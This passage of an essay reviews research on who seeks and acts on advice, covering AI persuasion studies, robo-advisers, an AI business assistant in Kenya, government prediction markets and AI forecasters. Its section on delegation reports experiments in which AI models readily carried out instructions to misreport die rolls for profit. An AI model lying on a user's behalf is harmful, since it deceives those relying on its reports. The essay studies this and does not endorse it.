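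The conversations worked even on people with entrenched beliefs, and also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't come up. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that they worked on people who strongly distrusted AI. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people to find out why the method works, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success with beliefs tied to a very old prejudice.

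A 20% fall in confidence could be enough to change a reckless decision. The misjudging manager in the drilling example is 98% sure that the rock is sound. If a conversation cut her confidence by 20%, to about 78%, she would put the chance of cracked rock at 22%, well above the 14% at which she stops drilling.

She may be harder to persuade than someone who believes a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks, though, because changing her mind would mean giving up a project that her income and reputation depend on. The researchers also chose the adviser and told it to argue, whereas people choosing for themselves might have picked one that agreed with them. These experiments support Leong's hope that responsible actors can use AI to persuade reckless ones, but they are much weaker evidence that reckless actors will seek out an adviser that contradicts them. A regulator might have to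 require the conversation before granting a drilling permit.

### Getting a machine to cheat

The nearest controlled evidence on tactical use comes from experiments on delegation, in which people have a machine act for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. In one, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and, depending on the condition, instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a general goal between accuracy and profit.

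About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That share fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for the machine, and to between 12% and 16% when they only had to set a goal. People also cheated more when they chose examples for the machine. Setting a goal or choosing examples let people get the machine to lie without telling it to, which may have made it easier to think of themselves as honest.

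*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports the same effects even when people had to delegate. So the extra cheating didn't come only from dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for AI models and for human agents. People didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

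A person who takes advice still has to act on it and can still feel responsible for the result, whereas a person who delegates can leave the dishonest act to the machine. The participants also learned nothing that could have improved their judgment, since they already knew what an honest report was. The experiments therefore show that AI can make people feel less bad about wrongdoing, but not whether an unscrupulous person gains more than a scrupulous one from a better forecast.

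Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

These results suggest that an AI tool can change whether someone acts cautiously or recklessly, which complicates the question of which kind of actor benefits more. Most of the people who gave the machine a dishonest goal would probably have reported their own rolls truthfully. An office that replaces its clerks with an AI and tells it to maximise profit might behave like an indifferent actor even if none of its staff are indifferent.

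### The missing experiment

None of these experiments sorted people by how willing they were to endanger others and then offered them AI advice on whether to go ahead with a plan. Choi and colleagues measured tolerance for risk, but in their main results they used it only to adjust for differences between participants, and investors in their simulation could not harm anyone else. Cheng and colleagues measured personality but not recklessness. None of the experiments tested racing actors, because no participant had a rival who would go ahead anyway.

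Like the experiments with human advisers, most of these show little about who would seek advice. A chatbot is so easy to consult that reckless people may ask it things they would never ask a colleague, but they may ask only how to carry out a plan they have already made.

The closest existing data on indifferent people may be in the charity experiment. Maier and colleagues recorded how much each participant with an adviser planned to give before the chat began, and their data are public. Other researchers could check whether people who planned to keep nearly everything responded differently to the AI from people who planned to be generous. With about 150 people talking to each kind of adviser, they could detect only a large difference.

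## Field studies that offered advice to investors, businesses and officials

Researchers have studied advice offered to people making real decisions, recording who took up the offer, who acted on the advice and whose results improved. Only one of these field studies tested a chatbot. The others involved portfolio software, breast screening, talks about research, cities' own experiments and a formula for scoring defendants.

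### Free advice that few investors wanted

In 2009 one of Germany's largest brokerages picked about 8,000 customers at random and offered them free investment advice. It emailed them first and phoned those who didn't respond. The advice came from software that works out how to get a better return for the risk, and the software didn't favor products that paid the brokerage high commissions. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) used the brokerage's records to see what the customers did.

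Only about 5% of the customers offered the advice, some 400 people, accepted it. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2011), in *Good Financial Advice*, describe them as older, richer and more financially sophisticated than the rest, and more likely to be men. Customers with the worst past returns could have gained much more from the advice but were less likely to accept it.

Most customers who accepted the advice then ignored it completely. More than a third did the opposite, buying securities that weren't on the list and selling ones the software had recommended keeping. Fewer than 200 of the 8,000 customers followed any of the advice. It would have cut the share of German stocks in customers' portfolios from 52% to 31%, leaving them less exposed to trouble in one country. Portfolios improved for those who followed it, and performance improved most for the least sophisticated investors.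 Those who accepted the advice but didn't follow it would have gained even more than those who did.

In the drilling example, a small fee could have deterred the misjudging manager, but the German study suggests that removing the fee may not be enough to get people to accept advice. But the customers who refused weren't necessarily sure of their own judgment. A phone call from a brokerage offering free advice sounds like a sales pitch, and earlier research had found that clients of advisers who earn commissions often end up with worse returns.

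The effort involved may also have put people off, since following the advice in full meant replacing about three-quarters of a portfolio on average. But these customers had already been turning over about 70% of their portfolios each year, so the work must have been somewhat familiar.

### One click to trade

A study from India seems at first to contradict the German one. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a robo-adviser (a program that gives automated investment advice) that an Indian brokerage launched in July 2015. The program worked out a better mix of shares for each customer and showed how it compared with their current one. The customer could then make all the recommended trades with one click.

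Investors who had held only one or two stocks gained most. On average, they roughly doubled the number of stocks they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Volatility fell less for investors who already held more than ten stocks. Their returns did not improve, and they paid more in fees because they traded more.

These results cover only people who chose to use the program. In an earlier version of the paper, D'Acunto and colleagues (2018) compared 11,265 users with 254,281 other customers who had made at least one trade, so users were about 4% of the total. The two groups were similar in age and sex. But in January 2016 the median user held 11 stocks, compared with 5 for the median non-user, and the median user's account was worth about four times as much. Users also logged in more often, and the stocks they bought did less badly.

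In both countries, then, the investors with the most to gain were less likely to use the advice. The few who do use it can still gain a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 investors hold two stocks each and would save $500 a year by using a program, while another 100 are well diversified and would save $50. Two people in the first group use it and ten in the second. A researcher studying the users will correctly find that the poorly diversified ones gain ten times as much. But most users gain little, and 98 of the 100 people who could have saved $500 never try the program. Users save an average of $125 a year, while everyone else would have saved about $285.

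A developer who measured only the benefits to current users would therefore underestimate how much the program could help people who now avoid it. The same could be true of AI forecasters if their users are mainly people who already make good decisions.

The evidence that the Indian program caused the gains is not conclusive. Most of it compares the same investors before and after they used the program, and an investor may start using it because she has already decided to invest differently. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore also looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned customers to promote the program, and compared customers who answered and used it during the call with those who missed the call. Returns again improved more for those who used it, and those with few stocks bought more, but there was no clear fall in risk. This comparison leaves out customers who answered and weren't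 interested, so the two groups may still have differed in how keen they were to change.

The single click probably helped people act on the advice, since approving a long list of trades one by one gives an investor many chances to reconsider. Even so, only about 38% of users who started with one or two stocks held more stocks a month after using the program.

Investors who hold only two stocks could easily reduce their risk, so some of them resemble misjudging actors, although others may enjoy the gamble. Neither study can show how indifferent actors would respond, because the investors were risking only their own savings.

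### Healthy women respond to screening advice

In medicine, researchers can measure more clearly who responds to a recommendation, because they can estimate each group's risk. In *Screening and Selection*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) examined the US recommendation that women start having mammograms at 40. They combined medical insurance claims with a model of how breast cancer develops.

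Women who started screening because of the recommendation were less likely to have cancer than women who had sought screening at a younger age or women who never got screened. Einav and colleagues had to infer the comparison with unscreened women from their model, because insurance claims don't show undetected tumours.

Raising the recommended starting age from 40 to 45 would lead to some additional deaths. Einav and colleagues calculate that there would be three times as many if the women who responded to the recommendation were a random selection, so a planner relying on the average woman's risk would overestimate the lives saved by starting at 40 rather than 45 by a factor of about three. In ecancer's *Can mammogram screening be more effective*, Tamar Oostrom, one of the researchers, suggests that aiming screening at higher-risk groups could work better.

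The pattern resembles propitious selection in insurance, where careful people buy more cover. But the younger women who sought screening on their own initiative had more cancer than those who waited for the recommendation, perhaps because some had found a lump or had relatives with the disease. If judgment aids attract the same mix of worried and careful users, a campaign urging all officials to consult an AI adviser before big decisions might mainly add careful officials, whose plans were already safe. Approaching the riskiest projects directly, such as dams that nobody has inspected for years, might prevent more harm.

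The comparison with reckless actors is limited, because a woman doesn't choose her risk of breast cancer and may miss screening because she has no time or no doctor. Still, the study shows that the value of a recommendation can depend heavily on who responds, even when the recommendation is the same for everyone.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) is the only field trial here that tested a chatbot. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan small-business entrepreneurs and gave a random group of them access to a business assistant built on GPT-4. They ran the experiment for five months and measured the assistant's effect on revenue and profit.

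The latest version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did almost 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The gap between the two groups was more than 0.2 standard deviations. The evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence that the more successful entrepreneurs gained.

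The two groups of entrepreneurs apparently differed in which advice they chose to act on. The weaker entrepreneurs don't seem to have fallen behind because they asked worse questions or got worse advice. A chatbot may suggest lower prices, more advertising and a new product, and its user has to decide which of these suits her shop. Introducing the research, the HBS AI Institute gives the hypothetical example of someone who gets five ideas from an AI, picks the wrong one, and may end up worse off than without AI.

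The trial fits Leong's claim that wiser people can better tell good advice from bad. If that is generally true, giving everyone the same adviser could widen the gap between good and bad decision-makers, even if they consult it equally often.

Poorly diversified investors gained in India while weaker entrepreneurs lost in Kenya, possibly because the Indian program offered one complete plan, so customers didn't have to choose among suggestions. If so, a forecaster that gives a single probability might be safer for someone with poor judgment than a chatbot that offers a dozen ideas. This is speculative, because the two studies differed in many other ways. Diversifying a portfolio, unlike running a shop, is a well-understood problem with a standard solution. The Kenyan entrepreneurs also used GPT-4, which is well behind current models, and newer models might give weaker entrepreneurs advice that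 is harder to misuse.

Skill also differs from caution, since a careful shopkeeper may earn low profits and one who sells unsafe medicines may earn high ones. If the Kenyan result applied to reckless actors, those who misjudge risks might choose the wrong advice and do worse, while shrewd ones who don't care about the risks might gain.

### Mayors who wanted evidence

Politicians have more power over other people than investors or shopkeepers do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested whether Brazilian mayors wanted research findings and would use them.

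In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own area. Hjort and colleagues gave them tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and the officials could spend some to learn a study's results. They were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for studies with many participants. On average, those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, although about a quarter of officials didn't change theirs at all. They showed little sign of favouring evidence that confirmed their views or of responding more to good news than to bad, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out either tendency.

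The second experiment took place at a convention in Brasília and covered 1,818 mayors. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Younger mayors and those with a college education were more likely to come. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election were no less likely to come than those in their first term, so a wish to win votes doesn't seem to explain their interest.

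Hjort and colleagues then asked local tax officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors hadn't been invited to the talk, 32% were sending them. Attending the talk raised that share by 10 percentage points, but because most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation itself would have raised it by only about 4 points.

The mayors were much more receptive than the German investors. They had already travelled to the convention, and the invitation came from an organisation they knew and trusted. The talk also described a cheap way to get residents to pay their taxes, which nearly every mayor wants. Their use of the advice was therefore close to tactical, and an indifferent mayor would have had as much reason to attend as a public-spirited one.

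Nobody at the convention told a mayor that a favourite project was dangerous and should stop. The children's programme in the first experiment comes somewhat closer, because a disappointing result could have been a reason to drop it. But the researchers measured only what officials believed a few minutes after seeing the result, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would have dropped the programme.

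### Cities that forgot to act

Even officials who ask for evidence and understand it may not use it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. The cities had worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments use psychology, to test whether changes to letters and emails would, for example, get more people to pay a fine. The cities later adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

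These should have been easy decisions, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the lawyers had already approved them. Staff hadn't generally misunderstood the findings either. Of the 15 recollections that DellaVigna and colleagues could check, 14 were correct.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that seemed to have made things worse. They adopted 38% of the changes with large effects and 17% of those with small ones, but chance could explain that difference.

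Adoption depended most on whether the city was already sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the new version of an existing message 67% of the time (14 out of 21). They adopted messages the team had created for the trial only 12% of the time (6 out of 52), and otherwise usually went back to sending nothing. Researchers and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 55.

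DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. When a letter already goes out every month, someone only has to change the wording, but a new letter needs someone to take charge of it. The same gap appeared within individual cities and for emails that cost almost nothing to send, so neither incompetent city governments nor printing costs seem to explain it. City staff told the researchers that making successful changes a priority for leaders would help them adopt those changes more than money, training or extra employees would. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders least helpful.

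If the cities had adopted every change that worked, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Because of inertia, the actual improvement was about 0.9 points.

These results bear on the argument that cautious institutions will adopt judgment aids too slowly. The cities' delays had no obvious connection to caution, since a clearer letter about a traffic fine endangers nobody. The argument may still be right if public bodies suffer more from inertia than unscrupulous groups do, but the study included no companies, criminals or other groups for comparison. The study also suggests that adding aids to existing procedures could help. For example, a planning department could add an AI flood forecast to its existing review of every building application. This would probably last longer than a separate forecasting service that officials had to remember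 to consult.

### A risk score for a judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a statistical tool much simpler than a modern AI system, in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation for the judge.

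The researchers calculated the recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half of them, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. So seeing the recommendation changed about one decision in eighteen, on balance. When the judge and the formula disagreed, the formula was usually harsher.

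Measuring whether the decisions improved is difficult, because nobody can know whether a person held on cash bail would have committed a crime if released without it. But because chance determined in which cases the judge saw the recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without it. They counted as errors both demanding cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble and releasing someone who then did.

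The recommendations didn't clearly improve the judge's accuracy, and seeing them didn't make the judge noticeably better at telling which ones to reject. But always following them would have been worse, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers also gave similar facts about each case to Llama 3, an AI model from 2024, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Current models might do better, especially with the full case file. The results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method.

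In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed other research on such tools and similarly concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

Researchers can't tell how careful people are from how often they override a tool unless they also know how good its advice is. The Dane County judge, for example, was right to be wary of the formula. A judge who overrides a risk score might look reckless to someone who worries only about crime, but needless detention is also harmful, because an innocent person can lose a job or a home. Real advisers are seldom as accurate as those in the laboratory studies of power, so some people have good reasons to ignore them.

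### Who sought, heeded and gained

The researchers in these seven studies didn't measure recklessness either. At most, they separated people by each person's risk or skill. In two studies they also decided who would get the advice, so the table can't show who would have sought it.

| People who could get advice | Who sought it | Who heeded it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| German brokerage customers | About 5%, mostly richer and more sophisticated | Fewer than half of those who accepted | Those who followed it, especially the least sophisticated |
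| Indian brokerage customers | About 4%, richer and better diversified than the rest | Of users with one or two stocks, 38% held more a month later | Mainly users with few stocks |
| American women reaching 40 | Those who responded had less cancer than those who never got screened | Responding meant getting screened | Fewer than expected, because those who responded were healthier |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | Researchers gave access at random | Strong and weak entrepreneurs acted on different advice | Perhaps the strong; the weak did almost 10% worse |
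| Brazilian mayors invited to a talk | 37.9%, more often younger and college-educated | Attending raised use of the letters by 10 points, from 32% | Not measured |
| American cities | All had agreed to run trials | 27% of tested changes adopted, 67% where a letter or email already existed | Cities got about a third of the possible improvement |
| A judge in Wisconsin | Researchers showed the score at random | Disagreement fell from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases | No clear gain in accuracy |

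## Forecasting and risk tools inside agencies, companies and banks

American cities adopted barely a quarter of the changes they had tested, but those changes were small, such as rewording a letter about a fine. Intelligence agencies exist to warn governments about wars and attacks, and a bank can fail if it misjudges its risks. They are therefore good places to check whether prudent institutions use better judgment when they have it.

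### The market on the classified network

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. People in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. For example, a price of $0.60 for a share that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date implies a chance of about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

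About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the US intelligence community's prediction market, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Hardly any of those forecasts reached the officials the agencies advise. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market while it existed.

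The market also never had a permanent host. The National Intelligence Council took it on for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, the agency that funds intelligence research and had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

IARPA funded a forecasting tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015. Several research teams competed to get the most accurate forecasts from prediction polls, in which people state a probability instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to avoid common biases and start from base rates, and it put them into teams. Most importantly, it used an algorithm to identify the superforecasters and gave their answers more weight.

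The tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's, but the agencies used them even less. The agencies circulated the project's training module among analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report.

### How much better the market was

Ignoring the market is more puzzling because its forecasts were good. The main evidence for this comes from Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports as questions on the market.

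The reports seldom gave numbers. In an example Stastny and Lehner made up to show the style, a report expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence in the next year. The matching market question asks whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. So five experienced analysts who took no part in the market read the reports and estimated the probability each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates.

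In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data and found a reason for doubt. The five readers had given their own forecasts before opening each report. Mandel scored all the forecasts by squared error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The market scored 0.188 and the readers' own forecasts 0.194, so analysts working alone did about as well as the market. The probabilities they inferred from the reports scored 0.252.

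Some of that poor score may be due to the readers rather than the reports, because it is hard to turn a page of careful prose into one number, and the readers' answers tended to follow their own opinions. Market participants also chose which questions to answer and when, while intelligence analysts usually have to cover the topics they are given.

Mandel's objection weakens the case for crowds more than the case for forecasts. A minister who reads "moderate confidence" has the same trouble interpreting it as the five readers did. If lone analysts can match the market when asked a precise question, the agencies could have had much of the benefit without a market by asking their own staff for numbers.

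### What the insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022, ranging from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. They asked what would help a new forecasting scheme survive past the research stage, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% to doubts or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% cited platforms that were too hard to use, and the same share cited distrust of methods whose workings people couldn't see.

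On bureaucratic politics, the interviewees described offices where nobody's job included using the forecasts and some people had reason to fear them. The market gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior analyst's. Numerical forecasts would also leave a record of who had been wrong, which one interviewee expected to worry middle managers. Two others called such managers risk-averse about new methods. This kind of caution protects careers, but it can leave a country more exposed to a surprise attack. An institution staffed by cautious people may therefore reject a tool that would make it more careful about the dangers it exists to watch for.

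Lack of interest is harder to condemn, because it can be reasonable when a more accurate probability wouldn't change the decision. One interviewee argued that few big foreign policy choices depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The cautious manager in the drilling example would leave the rock alone at either figure, so she would gain nothing by learning which was right. Another interviewee thought the designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". A third said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither the market nor the tournament systematically collected.

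But people can also ignore a probability that should change what they do. Samotin and colleagues cite research in which telling homeowners their flood risk had almost no effect on their willingness to buy flood insurance.

Ignorance should be the easiest obstacle to remove. One analyst said he had thought the market was a pastime for bored colleagues and had no idea its forecasts were worth anything. Still, several interviewees thought proof of accuracy would help less than one powerful supporter, such as an under-secretary who asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. Staff in the American cities likewise said that leaders' backing would help more than stronger evidence.

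Samotin and colleagues also asked whether the agencies should require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent said yes. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality and that it might turn analysts against the tool.

The researchers found most of the 25 interviewees through forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, so the group probably thought better of forecasting than most officials do. The percentages record the interviewees' opinions about causes, and the researchers were quite generous in deciding which answers counted towards an obstacle. All three researchers have also published work with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, which might make them quicker to look for fault in the agencies than in the tool.

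There is also no reckless group to compare the agencies with. Samotin and colleagues mention that China and Russia have begun building advanced AI into their national security systems, but they have no evidence on whether those governments heed its output any better than the agencies do.

### Attempts to start again

The US government didn't entirely give up on crowd forecasting. INFER, a forecasting programme that supports the US government and is now part of the research organisation RAND, announced in February 2023 that it would compare forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform with about 2,000 forecasters (INFER, 2023). Britain created Cosmic Bazaar to make its intelligence analysis more rigorous.

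In *Collaborative Intelligence* (December 2024), Turan, Hickman and Barrett urged the incoming administration to resume the intelligence agencies' own forecasting work. Like most of the interviewees, they blame internal politics for the earlier failure. They add that the tournaments used questions that were easy to write and score but less relevant to policy. They would have the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions, and would present the results as an addition to ordinary analysis so that analysts don't see them as a threat to their jobs.

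Britain's record is harder to follow. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply and manage crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions". But the head of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former Treasury official, writes in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026) that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar. The essay gives no date or reason for the closure.

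The essay is more informative about how Whitehall handles probabilities. A minister's private office or a senior official will often send back a percentage in a memo as too technical. If it gets through, the minister may not know what to do with it. According to the essay, numbers are useful instead when two people who have both been saying "likely" discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. An agency could get that benefit from a forecaster that was no more accurate than its staff.

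Two cautious public bodies, the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials, were interested in forecasting workshops. The workshops didn't happen because nobody would pay for them or for the six months it would take to get through the government's purchasing process. As a result, nobody found out whether these institutions would heed better judgment.

### Companies that tried markets and stopped

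A better sales forecast should earn a company money. Many companies have tried internal prediction markets, including Google, Ford, Microsoft, Siemens and Goldman Sachs, and the forecasts were often good. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the AI lending company Upstart, collects the results. At Siemens, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the firm's planning tools still suggested that it could finish on time. At Hewlett-Packard, a market forecast printer sales better than the firm's own process did. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at three firms and found that the markets beat the firms' experts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%.

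Most of these companies nevertheless dropped their markets after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when its collaboration with academics ended. Google's ended when its main supporters left, although Google later started another. As in the intelligence agencies, a market lasted as long as someone inside the organization was willing to push for it.

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon the markets than they are about why. One possible reason they give is that the improvement is too small to notice. A 25% fall in squared error shrinks the typical error by only about 13%, and a manager whose sales forecasts were off by 100 units and are now off by 87 may not notice the difference. Another, which they take from the economist Robin Hanson, is that markets take away people's excuses. A project leader who has promised to finish by June won't want colleagues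 betting publicly that the project will be late.

Yagudin and colleagues make a good argument for doubting that internal prediction markets are very valuable. Employees move between companies and take what they know with them, so if these markets had been very valuable, competitors would have found out and copied them. They advised Upstart not to set one up, except perhaps for limited purposes.

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, is equally sceptical in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*. He thinks forecasters blame bureaucracy and ignorance partly because it suits them. Leaders often come to him wanting to set up a market, and he nearly always advises against it.

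His main reason is that a market has to keep its players happy, and players want questions with clear answers. They will bet on whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by the end of October, but a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. A market also can't warn people of dangers nobody has thought to ask about. Running a market costs at least six figures, and most employees don't enjoy forecasting, so a small firm may never find enough people to take part.

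Story admits he was promoting an alternative from the Swift Centre, in which skilled forecasters explain their thinking about one large topic. His argument still weakens the inference that prudent institutions reject good advice because these markets failed, since some institutions may have judged correctly that the advice wasn't worth the resources it required.

### Believers who don't use forecasts

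The Swift Centre essay claims that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that promotes forecasting and careful reasoning about how to do good, struggle to use forecasts in their own decisions, including which projects to fund. Many of their staff read forecasts or enter tournaments, but according to the essay, probably few change their plans as a result.

If this is true, neither caution nor ignorance can explain it, because these organisations know how accurate good forecasters are and many of them exist to prevent disasters. But the essay bases the charge on one person's experience and gives no names or numbers, and its author competes for funding with the forecasting platforms it criticises. A simple check would be to sample such organisations' grants and count how many had a forecast on record before the money went out.

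Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty in which the United States and China slow down AI and verify the slowdown by monitoring data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement had just put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He stayed hopeful, deciding that the question was too unlike the ones on which AI forecasters had a proven record. He then admitted that he had been writing about how stubbornly other people would refuse to trust these systems, and had rejected them himself the first time their forecasts conflicted with his view of the world.

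He has decent reasons. AI forecasters are weaker on questions about AI progress and on unusual events, and a 1% chance of avoiding a catastrophe may be well worth pursuing. But a reckless actor could defend himself in the same way, because almost every dangerous new project is unlike the cases on which a forecaster has been tested. Even someone who sincerely wants good advice can find a respectable reason to ignore the part that is unwelcome.

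### Which obstacles an AI forecaster removes

AI forecasters avoid several of the problems that made the markets fail. They don't need players, so nobody has to write questions that are fun to bet on. Alexander bought a forecast on whether a project would halve the number of colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and came with an explanation and 212 sources. Human superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Story says an internal tournament costs at least about $100,000, which would buy 12,500 forecasts at the price Alexander paid.

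An AI forecaster can also explain its forecasts, which officials wanted but did not get from the intelligence market. An analyst can consult it without publicly challenging a superior. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), so doubts about accuracy should also fade.

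The interviewees most often mentioned other obstacles. If nobody in an office has the job of using forecasts, buying software won't change that. A minister who sees no use for a crowd's probability may see no use for an AI's either, although Alexander thinks people will accept a figure like 11% more easily from an AI because they already imagine that machines think that way.

Knowing what to ask may become the scarcest skill. In the Swift Centre essay, people who built AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, said their users didn't know which issues to focus on and wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. Leong expected this difficulty to hold back reckless actors who got a good system, but it seems to hold back conscientious officials too.

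### Who buys AI forecasts

Financial firms seem to be moving faster than governments. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a commercial prediction market, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a forecaster built by the investment firm Bridgewater. In the busiest prediction markets, this system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. A trader can profit from a small improvement like this that a minister would hardly notice.

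Investment has followed the same pattern. The London AI forecasting company Mantic raised $4 million in 2025 from backers including DRW, known mainly as a trading firm (Tech.eu, *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported that financial institutions had come to see prediction markets as useful for hedging risks and trading on economic events. River Markets, a start-up that gives professional traders access to many of these markets in one place, had just raised $8.5 million.

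Public bodies appear in the record mostly as researchers and possible customers. In 2024 Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to present AI-assisted intelligence to strategic decision-makers. In early 2024 a £66,201 British public contract paid for three months' work on forecasting AI developments and their risks, but the notice doesn't mention buying an AI forecaster (Contracts Finder, 2024). Cassi, a company co-founded by a former adviser to the prime minister, offers an AI forecasting platform to government, finance and military commanders. It raised £500,000 in December 2025, according to its lawyers, Mishcon de Reya (2025).

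The evidence is consistent with traders being ahead, but it can't show by how much, because none of it counts customers. Investing in a forecasting company isn't the same as acting on its forecasts. An intelligence agency that relied on such a company would probably keep quiet about it, while a start-up that beats the market has a strong reason to publicize it.

Still, there is good reason to expect them to be ahead, and it has little to do with caution. A trader who learns that an event is more likely than the price implies knows at once what to do, keeps the profit, and finds out within weeks whether the forecast was right. An official who learns that a war is more likely than her colleagues think has to persuade them, gets no bonus if she succeeds, and may never know whether the warning prevented anything. If uptake depends on how directly people profit from a forecast, then fraudsters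 and smugglers have incentives closer to the trader's than to the official's.

Traders' lead may matter less than it appears, because rivals with equally good forecasters cancel out each other's edge. The founder who made $2 million said he couldn't repeat it because he had already used his AI to make the easy money on Kalshi, and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

### Banks that measure their own risk

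Banks offer a better test than agencies or trading firms because researchers can measure both how seriously a bank takes its own warnings and how much risk it runs. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses) during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

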